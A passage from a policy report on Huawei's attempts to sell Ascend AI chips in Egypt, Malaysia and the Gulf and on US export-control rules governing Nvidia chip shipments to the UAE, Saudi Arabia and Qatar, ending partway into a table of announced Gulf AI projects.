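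Huawei apparently chose the quantity of 2,000 chips itself, so it is fairly direct evidence of what the company could spare. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, so 2,000 would be 0.25 percent of that year's output. They would have provided about as much computing power as 760 Nvidia H100s, or roughly 300 Nvidia GB300s. G42 and Humain may each buy up to 35,000 GB300s.

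In May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips by 2026 for a national AI system. The government quickly backed away from this, according to theCUBE Research's *Sovereignty just acquired a pyramid-shaped target*. A year later it was leaning towards Huawei again, this time the 910C chip for a programme worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million), according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports* (Stan, 2026). If it signs, it will be the first foreign government to openly choose Chinese accelerators over American ones.

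The budget roughly limits the size of the order. Epoch uses a cost of $38 million per megawatt for complete data centres, so $494 million would pay for 13 megawatts. Ascends at Huawei's Horinger site average 1.5 kilowatts each, so 13 megawatts would be enough for nearly 9,000 of them. The order could be much smaller, because a national AI programme has other costs.

Malaysia is looking at the older 910C because Huawei still makes the 950 in limited numbers. But the 910C depends on stockpiled foreign memory, which Epoch expects to run out in 2026, so a Malaysian order in 2027 would compete with Chinese customers for whatever chips remained.

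Mark Chen, who runs Huawei Cloud in Latin America, said in June 2026 that the company was studying whether to install Ascend 950s in its own cloud there, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026). Chen gave no timeline and described the 950 family as "still in the early stages" of deployment in China. With a cloud, Huawei could start with a few hundred chips, keep ownership of them and share them among many customers. It could do the same in the Gulf, where it already has a data-centre region in Riyadh.

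### Huawei's bid in Egypt

In August 2026 Huawei responded to an Egyptian government tender for AI data centres, according to documents obtained by Bloomberg. It proposed 1,408 Ascend 950s for a cloud to train models, and 600 more chips, either 950s or the older 910B, in two clusters for inference. It planned to build the infrastructure in 12 months. Stan identifies the 950s as the 950DT version, so Huawei was now offering a foreign customer its best chip.

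The system would still have been small. If all 2,008 chips were 950DTs, they would provide about 1,000 H100e, the computing power of 400 GB300s, which fit in six of Nvidia's racks, though their memory bandwidth would match that of about 1,000 GB300s. They would need less than 4 megawatts of IT power and make up 0.6 percent of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Egypt's tender presumably set the size, so the bid doesn't show that 2,008 chips was the most Huawei could spare.

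Egypt wanted the data centres for military, surveillance and other government work. Huawei's partner was iFlytek, a Chinese maker of voice-recognition and surveillance technology. Both companies have been on a US trade blacklist since 2019. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, their 102-page presentation offered a platform that shows a whole city on one screen and systems that recognise vehicles and people using a national population database. One slide carried the badge of China's Ministry of Public Security. Software like this needs far less computing power than training a leading AI model, so a couple of thousand weaker chips could have been enough.

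Huawei also knew Egypt well. It has worked there for 25 years, has run the country's first public cloud region since 2024 and has trained 10,000 developers there, according to theCUBE Research. American AI companies had mostly overlooked Egypt.

### The American response

When the Trump administration learned of the bid, the State Department contacted Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about forming a consortium to make a rival offer. Bloomberg said this might be the first time the United States and China had competed directly for a government AI data centre. A State Department spokesman said that Egypt was one of dozens of countries in talks with Washington about American AI. Exporting AI chips to Egypt has required US permission since 2023, so the administration also had some control over any American offer.

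American projects elsewhere in Africa gave buyers little reason to choose US suppliers. According to theCUBE Research, a $1 billion Microsoft project in Kenya had failed in May for lack of power infrastructure, and the US programme to promote AI exports had yet to produce a deal.

Xi Jinping arrived in Cairo on 1 September for what Fortune (2026) calls his first trip to Egypt in a decade. He and President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi agreed to expand cooperation on AI and technology. After Xi left, Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hindi, met a group of American data-centre developers, according to Egyptian state media cited in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026).

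On 8 September three companies signed agreements in Cairo for an AI data centre using Nvidia technology. *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre* (Williams, 2026) describes their roles. Vodafone Business will provide cloud services and bring in corporate customers. Cassava Technologies, an African technology group, will run the site and rent out the GPUs. Elsewedy Electric, an Egyptian company, will handle construction and power. The project gives the United States a chip sale, but none of the three companies is American, and the consortium that the State Department had in mind is not among them.

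The centre's first phase will have 20 megawatts of capacity, cost $200 million and last three years, according to AFP's *مصر تخطط لإنشاء مركز لبيانات الذكاء الاصطناعي بكلفة مليار دولار* (2026). Most headlines gave the capacity of the whole centre as 200 megawatts and its cost as $1 billion.

Even those sums look too low for a site full of new accelerators. At Epoch's $38 million per megawatt, $1 billion would pay for about 26 megawatts. A 20-megawatt site could hold 6,600 to 9,300 GB300s, depending on whether the 20 megawatts includes cooling, and the processors alone would cost $260 million to $370 million. The $200 million probably covers the building, its electrical equipment and a modest first batch of chips. That batch could still provide much more computing power than Huawei offered. For $50 million, Cassava could buy about 1,250 GB300s, with three times the computing power of all 2,008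 Ascends.

Williams found no reported construction milestones or customer contracts as of 7 November. Cassava had promised to have Nvidia chips running in South Africa by June 2025 but didn't begin installing them until March 2026. Egypt has been short of electricity for years. Huawei's 12-month schedule looks faster, but no one has seen the company complete an Ascend site abroad.

### Whether Egypt rejected Huawei

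Egypt does not appear to have announced a rejection of Huawei's bid. Thompson (2026) wrote on 8 September, the day of the Nvidia signing, that Egypt had yet to announce a decision. AFP's report on the Nvidia centre doesn't mention the bid. *Egypte zet stap naar eerste AI-datacenter met Nvidia* (2026), a report by Bloomberg and the Dutch agency ANP on Nieuws.nl, mentions the bid as background but doesn't give its outcome. Lee's headline implies that Washington won a contest, but the article cites no Egyptian decision against Huawei.

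Egypt may not have to choose between the two projects. Huawei was bidding to equip the security services and other parts of government with a few megawatts of computing. The Nvidia centre will rent computing to companies and is meant to grow to 200 megawatts. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that neither Cairo nor Beijing wants an exclusive relationship. China is Egypt's largest trading partner, and Fortune reports that Egypt regards the relationship as a way to diversify its partnerships.

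Egypt's later announcements mostly favour American suppliers. In late September its communications ministry was preparing a cooperation agreement with Nvidia (Whitehead, *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups*, 2026). In November a US company, Aedan Looking Glass, joined a Saudi-backed developer to plan a $750 million AI centre in the new administrative capital (XOL Africa, *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt’s New Capital*, 2026). But Huawei has more chances to bid, because Egypt wants five to seven "mega data centres" within four to five years (Whitehead, *Egypt Plans Up to Seven ‘Mega Data Centres’, Targets Exports by 2030*, 2026).

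If Huawei has lost the tender, a lack of chips is an unlikely reason, since it would have needed so few.

### Software, support and finance

Huawei's software is harder to sell abroad than in China. Most AI programs run on Nvidia's CUDA software, and moving them to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, takes engineers who know both. An Egyptian ministry would start with much less expertise than DeepSeek, which itself struggled with Huawei's Ascend chips. As the first foreign customer, the ministry would also have no other foreign user to learn from.

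Huawei's offer to Egypt avoided some of these problems. The ministry would receive finished applications from iFlytek, whose model already runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. TheCUBE Research says the two companies would also operate the system, which would solve the staffing problem but leave Egypt dependent on them for repairs, updates and access to its own data. American suppliers can impose a similar arrangement, because US licences may include conditions on who works at a site.

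This kind of package suits a government that wants a few specific services, but not most of the customers planned for the large Gulf sites. OpenAI and Microsoft wrote their systems for other hardware and would also have legal reasons to avoid Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei could realistically compete only for the smaller share of computing that Gulf governments and companies want for their own use.

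Huawei's strongest advantage in Egypt may have been finance. Egypt has more than $165 billion of external debt, and its Suez Canal revenue has fallen sharply. TheCUBE Research cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found Chinese state banks had made more than $30 billion of credit available to Huawei's customers. Analysts said this let Huawei undercut competitors by around 30 percent. TheCUBE concluded that an American bid in dollars, without cheap loans, could not compete. About a week later, the three companies signed for the Nvidia centre. This suggests that Huawei's credit was not decisive, though it doesn't disprove TheCUBE's argument, because the public reports don't explain how the companies will finance the centre. Credit would matter even less in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, where sovereign funds already have the money.

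### The US warning about using Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, warned companies worldwide about Huawei's chips. The warning rests on General Prohibition 10, which bars anyone from selling, buying, financing, storing or using an item covered by US export controls while knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur (quoted at length in Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace*, 2025).

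The legal argument runs as follows:

1. Chinese companies probably designed or made their advanced chips in violation of US controls.
2. If so, General Prohibition 10 applies to those chips wherever they are.
3. BIS has publicly told industry about the suspected violation, so a buyer can hardly claim not to know.
4. A company that uses the chips may therefore be breaking US law, even if neither it nor the seller is American.

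The official text is worded more cautiously than a ban. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) says that using the chips "risks violating" US controls and "may" lead to enforcement. Descriptions from 2026 are still conditional. In August, Bloomberg wrote that using some Huawei accelerators without US approval could bring legal penalties, and in September, Stan wrote that buying them could break the rules.

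BIS named three chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, but Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* notes that the list is not exhaustive. The 950DT that Huawei offered Egypt is probably covered too, because its total processing performance is about 8,000, compared with about 6,000 for the listed 910B.

The case against the older chips may be easier to prove because many of their dies came from TSMC while Huawei was under US restrictions. SMIC makes the 950's dies, so BIS would probably have to base a case against that chip on the American technology in SMIC's machines or in Huawei's design software.

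Stan notes that no government has tested the warning by openly defying it, and Bloomberg could not establish whether American officials raised it with Cairo. Washington would find it hard to punish an Egyptian security ministry that buys nothing from American chip companies. It has much more power over G42 and Humain, whose plans depend on continued American approval. Even a small Ascend purchase could put a much larger Nvidia order at risk, so the warning probably deters Gulf buyers more than Egypt or Malaysia.

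### What Chinese companies supply in the Gulf

Chinese technology companies do a lot of business in the Gulf, but little of it involves large numbers of accelerators. Lee, writing for the US-founded broadcaster Alhurra, counts dozens of agreements in Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2018. Huawei agreed in 2020 to develop AI for Arabic script and speech. Alibaba's cloud business works on Saudi smart-city projects, which use sensors and software to manage services such as traffic. SenseTime, a facial-recognition company from Hong Kong, supplied systems for the Riyadh Season entertainment festival. Baidu signed partnerships on cloud computing and self-driving research in 2023.

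Most of these contracts have no disclosed value. The largest known one is a $206 million joint venture that SenseTime announced in 2022. The full sum would buy about 5,000 GB300 chips, which would use roughly 10 megawatts.

Telecoms equipment gives Huawei a more lasting position, because operators keep networks for many years and rely on the manufacturer to maintain them. The Emirati operator e& kept working with Huawei even after G42 broke with the company. TheCUBE Research argues that Huawei became the world's largest telecoms supplier partly by entering neglected markets with small orders, and that it was trying the same approach in Egypt. Huawei could make more telecoms equipment when customers wanted it, but it can't yet do the same with its Ascend AI chips, because Chinese factories make too little high-bandwidth memory.

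Chinese cloud companies are also expanding in Saudi Arabia. At the LEAP technology conference in Riyadh in early September 2026, ByteDance's cloud business, BytePlus, announced a partnership with the Saudi telecoms company Mobily to build its first physical cloud infrastructure in the Middle East. Tencent also announced investment in the kingdom, according to *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (Warner, 2026). *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (Warner, 2026) reports that a senior Saudi official spoke of a "great wave" of Chinese scientific innovation.

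An ordinary cloud can store files and run websites without any accelerators, so the BytePlus project may need few or none at first. If ByteDance wants to offer large AI models from Saudi Arabia, it will need accelerators, and Washington would probably not let it buy American ones. It would then have to use Ascends or other Chinese accelerators, which it also needs at home, or rent computing from someone with an American licence.

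Gulf companies can run Chinese AI models without any Chinese hardware. Developers such as DeepSeek publish their models' learned numbers, called weights, so that anyone can download a model and run it. A Saudi company could run a DeepSeek model on Nvidia chips in its own building, and DeepSeek could not switch the model off or see what users typed. TheCUBE Research recommends that governments host such open-weight models themselves to depend less on any one supplier.

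The developer still has some influence because it chose the training data and decided how the model handles politically sensitive questions, and a local company might not change either. Popular Chinese models could also help Huawei sell chips later. DeepSeek already runs its latest models on Huawei's Ascend 950 line in China, so a Gulf company that uses those models would have less software to rewrite if it bought Ascend chips.

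### Influence without large data centres

A company that runs a data centre is subject to the laws of its own country as well as those of the country where the data centre is located. Both the United States and China have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how far each government's legal reach extends by using public information to identify the operators of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects. The projects are in 123 countries outside the United States and represent a combined investment of $360 billion.

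| Operator's home country | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| China, counting only sites outside China | 6% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

Chinese companies operate a fair number of foreign data centres, but most are small and very few are for AI. They are concentrated in Africa and South Asia. Saudi Arabia is one of only five countries where Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators, and the American ones generally accounted for more of the investment in those countries. American companies had some role, such as supplying hardware or money, in projects worth 93 percent of AI investment, compared with 0.3 percent for Chinese companies. Every AI project whose GPUs the researchers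 could identify used American designs.

The study has serious gaps. Its data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf's gigawatt plans and Huawei's export offers. Many projects had no published investment value, and Chinese companies may disclose less than American ones. But even if Chinese companies ran every AI project without a known operator, they would have 25 percent of AI investment, less than half the American share. Large American deals in the Gulf since the study period have probably widened the difference.

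A legal claim also does not guarantee control because, as Richardson and colleagues note, it depends on enforcement and on whether the company cooperates. If Beijing demanded data from a Chinese cloud in Riyadh, the Saudi government, which has authority over the building and the staff, could object.

A small system can give its supplier more than its investment value suggests. A population database or a city's camera network may need only a few megawatts of computing, yet hold information that no AI training cluster does. TheCUBE Research cites two African examples. Le Monde reported in 2018 that the African Union's headquarters, which used Huawei equipment, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. All parties denied the report. The Wall Street Journal found that Huawei technicians had helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, but found no evidence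 that Beijing or Huawei's leadership was directly involved.

China can therefore gain access, commercial relationships and perhaps intelligence in the Gulf with the equipment it already sells. But that equipment would not let Humain train a large national model or G42 fill a gigawatt campus, and it gives Beijing little power over those projects, whereas Washington can delay them by withholding chips.

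The first Ascend chips in the Gulf may well go into one of these existing businesses. Huawei could add a few hundred to its Riyadh cloud region without winning a tender, and people outside the company might not know.

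## How the United States licenses chips for the Gulf

The United States can control Nvidia chips made in Taiwan because their production depends on American technology. The foreign direct product rule brings such chips under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. A shipment from Taipei to Abu Dhabi may therefore need a US license even if it never passes through the United States.

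In December 2026 Microsoft and G42 could bring GB300s into the UAE without a licence, but Humain still needed one to bring the same chips into Saudi Arabia.

### The first controls and the Diffusion Rule

BIS first restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, including all six Gulf monarchies. The purpose was still to restrict China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), a summary by a trade law firm, describes the package as closing loopholes in the earlier rules.

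BIS picked the countries from its existing country groups, which can overlap. Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and D:4 contains countries that raise concerns about missile technology. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman were all in D:4, so their missile-technology classification determined whether they could buy AI chips freely. BIS exempted close partners in groups A:5 and A:6.

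The main threshold for a controlled chip was a total processing performance (speed times bits per number) of 4,800. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, is just above that at 4,992 (312 × 16). The GB300 scores at least eight times as high. BIS also controlled a second category of somewhat weaker chips.

Gulf companies could still apply for licences, and G42 worked to become an acceptable customer. It scrapped its Huawei equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. The two companies backed the deal with binding security assurances to the US and Emirati governments, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Giving up Huawei equipment had in effect become a condition for getting American chips, although no published export rule required it.

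In October 2024 BIS let data centres qualify in advance as "validated end users". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains that a site which met strict physical and cybersecurity standards could receive chips under one general authorisation instead of a series of licences. The UAE list of July 2026 also relies on approving the customer once, but it names companies rather than sites.

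The Biden administration's last attempt to control chip exports was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required a licence to export the most powerful chips almost anywhere in the world. Countries in its middle tier, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, would each have had a basic allowance of about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027, with more available to approved data-centre operators. The rule also covered the weights of some advanced AI models. It gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of its requirements (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, 2025).

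Two days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials to ignore it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS formally repealed most of it on 19 November 2026. Older legal guides that describe the rule as unenforced but still in the regulations are therefore out of date.

### The 2025 framework and the first large licences

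The United States and the UAE signed their AI framework on 15 May 2025. The reported annual quota of 500,000 chips was ten times the Diffusion Rule's basic three-year allowance. In return, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Matching the full campus would cost about another $300 billion, based on Jensen Huang's estimate.

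The framework did not authorise any shipments, and G42 waited six months for permission to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, about a third of the 100,000 a year reportedly meant for it. Humain received the same allowance.

The government has published little about the security and reporting conditions on the two approvals. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that some Emirati companies built their own compliance systems to meet US demands on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion. The law firm expects Washington to hold other companies in the region to similar standards.

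### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE out of groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 and into A:5, the group with the most favourable treatment. The UAE was the first Arab country to get that status (Ata, 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*).

The main reason BIS gave for the change was the UAE's military partnership with the United States. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites Emirati support during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), a review of the 18 months before the rule, had already found that Washington was increasingly using export controls for foreign policy rather than mainly for national security.

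Membership of A:5 would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, but BIS wrote an exception that kept it for the UAE. Under the rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a chip shipment is exempt only if the "ultimate consignee" (the party that receives it) and all end users are on a list of approved entities. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) contrasts this with press coverage that described advanced computing hardware as licence-free for the whole country.

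The list has three parts:

- **Emirati government agencies**, including the defence ministry and armed forces. State-owned companies, contractors and organisations that receive government grants don't qualify through their connection to the state.
- **G42 and Core42**, G42's cloud computing business. The G42 entry also names its subsidiary G42 Cloud Technology.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries**: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI.

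The American companies and the government agencies can also use a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers many other sensitive goods. A data-centre builder might use it to import thermal cameras for site security. G42 and Core42 are approved only for computing equipment.

The rule does not name Khazna, which is building the Abu Dhabi campus and is mostly owned by G42. It automatically extends approval to subsidiaries of the American companies but has no such provision for G42's subsidiaries. If Khazna only provides the building and electricity, it may not count as a consignee or end user. An exporter would still want to settle Khazna's status before shipping chips to it.

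MGX, the Abu Dhabi AI investment company, isn't on the list either. BIS says it intends to review licence applications involving MGX favourably, but Morgan Lewis points out that this statement appears only in the introduction to the rule and doesn't authorise anything by itself.

Any other company in the UAE can ask to join the list. BIS considers the applicant's ability to follow the rules and its record of doing so. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to notify the company. The Defense and Energy departments, which normally help review export licences, have no stated role.

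The rule doesn't limit the number of chips, so if the reported annual quotas for American companies and G42 still apply, the two governments are enforcing them in some other way. The promise of matching investment isn't a legal condition of the approvals, though BIS said in July that the UAE had reaffirmed it.

BIS expected the whole change to cut licence applications by about 50 a year, saving 25 hours of work and $950. Those figures are a poor measure of the change's effect on the chip trade, because one application can cover tens of thousands of accelerators.

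### The April 2027 deadline for G42

The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. BIS explains in the rule's introduction that the two companies must become "U.S. companies" by then or apply again through the ordinary process for joining the list.

Morgan Lewis notes that the rule doesn't define "US company". Moving G42's headquarters or legal registration to the United States might be enough, or BIS might want American owners. An ownership requirement would be awkward for G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. The list also provides for the approval to expire automatically unless BIS issues a notice, so G42 could meet the condition and still lose its approval.

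G42 might still be able to buy chips after expiry. The company could apply to stay on the list, and BIS would have 30 days to decide. G42 may also have some of its November 2025 allowance left, since BIS licences generally last four years. The rule does not require G42 to give up chips it has already received.

The deadline gives Washington regular leverage over G42 that it lacks over the American companies on the list, whose approvals have no end date. If the UAE fell behind on its investments in the United States, or G42 went back to Huawei, BIS could let the approval lapse without writing a new rule. The deadline also gives G42 a reason to take delivery of as many chips as it can before April, at a time when Nvidia's supply is very tight.

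The pressure to avoid Huawei comes from BIS's discretion over the list of approved recipients and from its separate warning about Ascend chips. The rule itself doesn't mention Huawei. The telecoms company e&, which kept working with Huawei, is not an approved recipient, and being state-owned doesn't help it qualify.

### One shipment to three buyers

Suppose a manufacturer is about to send 100 GB300 racks to Abu Dhabi in January 2027. They hold 7,200 accelerators, worth about $290 million at Epoch's price, and need 14 to 15 megawatts of IT power. The exporter has to go through the same questions for every buyer:

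1. Is the chip controlled? The GB300 is, by a wide margin.
2. Does the UAE require a licence? It does, unless the exception applies.
3. Are the consignee and every end user on the list, and approved for computing equipment?
4. Does the exporter know of a forbidden user or use?

**Microsoft** easily passes on the third question because the parent company's approval covers its Emirati subsidiary. If Microsoft installs the racks in a G42 building, the landlord's parent is also on the list. The customers who rent computing time from Microsoft probably don't need to be listed, since BIS has traditionally not treated renting a computer as receiving it. Microsoft can import the racks without a licence. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to keep records and continue checking customers, end uses and sanctions even when they need no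 licence.

G42 can also import the racks in January if it will use them itself or share them with another approved company, such as OpenAI. If it plans to hand 10 of the racks to an Emirati bank, the exporter needs a licence because the bank is not an approved end user. If a memory shortage delays the shipment from January to May, G42's approval will expire before the racks leave the factory, and either G42 will need a new approval or the exporter will need a licence.

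**An unlisted Emirati company**, such as a property developer with a new data centre, fails at the third question. It can apply for a licence or ask to join the list, which should take about five weeks if BIS keeps to its deadlines. It could also rent computing from Microsoft or G42 instead of importing anything, which is probably easiest for a company that needs only a few racks.

Covington (2026) explains that even an approved recipient needs a licence if the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, or if they will train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of a Chinese party. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance on 31 May that exporters need licences for Chinese-owned companies wherever they are, so ByteDance could not avoid the rule by opening an office in Dubai.

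BIS has also written a rule that would extend other restrictions to affiliates of companies on its blacklists, but has suspended it until 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). If the suspension ends, exporters to the Gulf will have to check more closely who owns their customers.

### Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf states

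Saudi Arabia remains in group D:4 and has no list of approved companies. Humain needs further licences for any chips beyond the 35,000 approved in 2025. At about 500,000 GB300s per gigawatt, that approval covers roughly 1 percent of the company's long-term target of 6.6 gigawatts.

American companies have no automatic exemption from chip licensing in Saudi Arabia. Amazon can send GB300s to its own subsidiary in the UAE without a licence, but it needs one for a site in Riyadh. This may push American cloud companies towards the UAE when they could build in either country.

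The November 2026 rule left this difference in place. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule restored the older licence requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, after BIS removed the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement. The rule also extended the restored requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the shipments, so they can now supply their own data centres in Malaysia more easily than in Saudi Arabia.

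The repeal makes it unclear whether unlisted Emirati companies still need a licence for the strongest chips. In July BIS controlled exports to them by continuing to enforce the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement for those chips. That requirement is now gone, and the summary of the November rule doesn't mention the UAE among the countries it adds. Unlisted companies will probably still need a licence, because in July BIS named the UAE in a separate provision on weaker accelerators, and it would make little sense to require licences for those while letting GB300s in freely.

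Morgan Lewis expected the UAE rule to become the template for other Gulf states. Qatar's deal of 23 November also favours American-owned data centres, but its published terms cap the number of chips at 300,000, while the Emirati list is open-ended.

| Recipient | Licence needed for GB300s in December 2026? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
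| Eight listed US companies, in the UAE | No | No expiry date |
| G42 and Core42 | No | Approval expires 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies in the UAE | Yes | Can apply to join the list |
| Humain | Yes | Up to 35,000 chips approved in November 2025 |
| American companies in Saudi Arabia | Yes | No list of exempt companies |
| Buyers in Qatar | Covered by a government agreement | Up to 300,000 chips, two-thirds of them for US-owned sites |

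### Preventing remote use by Chinese companies

For most of the time since 2022, export controls did little to stop Chinese companies from renting time on chips in places such as Abu Dhabi. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces the gap to a January 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. BIS confirmed that view in 2014. In May 2025 it warned that some training for Chinese customers could need a licence, but only if someone knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

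BIS closed much of the gap with its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, following an executive order that changed the government's terminology. BIS (2026) disclosed in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is unusual for an export control. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Huang.

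An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS set the threshold at a combined total processing performance of 12 million:

Chips at the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ total processing performance per chip

The threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, which score about 15,800 each. For the GB300 it is between 200 and 300 chips, depending on whether the chip's score is based on 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. A gigawatt site could reach the threshold with three or four of its 7,000 racks.

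The limit is too low to train a leading model. Training Meituan's LongCat 2.0 took about 10²⁵ operations, and 300 GB300s using 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of peak speed would need more than a year to perform that many. A Chinese company could still use a few hundred chips to run a model for customers or to adapt an existing one.

The rule also tries to prevent simple workarounds. BIS adds together data centres that are networked to share work, so Abu Dhabi could not avoid the threshold by splitting the campus into smaller linked sites. If G42 imported chips for an Emirati customer and later rented a large block of them to a Chinese one, it would then need a licence. Data centres that already had large Chinese customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to keep serving them.

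Some openings remain for Chinese customers. BIS will decide applications case by case, without a presumption of refusal. It exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, on the grounds that they don't pose the same security threat. The exemption could help ByteDance, whose video apps depend on such systems and which is expanding its cloud business in Saudi Arabia. BIS also counts computing by data centre or linked group, so a Chinese customer might rent 200 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Deliberately splitting rentals this way could break other rules against evasion, but to detect it, the operators would have to find out about each other's rentals.

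The controls depend on what exporters and operators know about their customers. BIS requires them to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an operator can't avoid responsibility by not asking questions. A shell company with an Emirati or Singaporean address could still get past an honest but superficial check.

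Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about earlier remote access "significant but contestable". If BIS treated past rentals as violations, companies that had relied on its 2009 opinion would probably challenge it in court. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and may still revise it.

### What is known about enforcement

BIS keeps at least one export control officer in the UAE and works with local authorities. In the July rule, it acknowledged that smuggling networks could try to exploit the country's trade links and new status, but it gave no figures for inspections or inspection staff.

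The security conditions on the 2025 licences apply to chips shipped under those licences, but the July list contains no equivalent conditions for the chips G42 now buys without a licence. G42 still has a strong incentive to keep its safeguards, because BIS will look at the company's record if G42 has to reapply in April. Exporters must keep records, so BIS can trace shipments later even though it no longer approves each one in advance.

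The case that has attracted the most attention in Congress involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. House Democrats are seeking records of an investigation into the company. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers want to know whether officials mishandled the investigation. The outcome will matter to Abu Dhabi and Riyadh, because licences there depend on the same agency to detect diversion and act on it.

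Washington can also punish governments. In the November rule, BIS threatened to impose import restrictions and new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, and to lower their status in the export control system. The UAE could lose the A:5 status it gained in July. Carrying out such a threat would also hurt American companies, which expect to own or use most of the chips in the country.

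### Bills in Congress

The executive branch made all of these changes and can reverse them just as quickly. Three bills would give Congress more say, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026.

The Chip Security Act is the most relevant to the Gulf. It would require controlled chips to have a way to verify their location and exporters to report signs of diversion. Without sending an inspector, BIS could then detect that a rack had left Abu Dhabi. Location checks would not reveal a Chinese customer using the rack remotely, so the bill would supplement the November rule rather than replace it.

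The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress 30 days to block chip export licences, a process similar to its review of large arms sales. The bill is aimed mainly at China and would have little effect on sales to approved buyers in the UAE, who no longer need licences.

The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on selling chipmaking machines to China. It would affect Gulf buyers only indirectly, if Huawei had fewer accelerators to offer them.

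## What has been announced, licensed and built in the Gulf

In early December 2026, no gigawatt-scale AI site was running in the Gulf. The UAE had just finished two buildings with room for 200 megawatts of computers, and Saudi Arabia had AMD accelerators in service at a site of unknown size. Companies and governments in the two countries had announced nearly 12 gigawatts of capacity.

The rows in the table overlap. Stargate UAE is part of the Abu Dhabi campus, and Humain's deals with chip companies probably all count towards its overall target. The licence column covers only published US approvals. Approved companies in the UAE have not needed individual licences since July 2026, so they may have imported more than the column shows.

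| Project | Owner | Chip supplier | Announced power | Chips licensed | Chips delivered | Power running | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, all phases | G42 | Nvidia for the first cluster; otherwise unknown | 5,000 MW | Unknown | Unknown | 0 MW | November 2026 |
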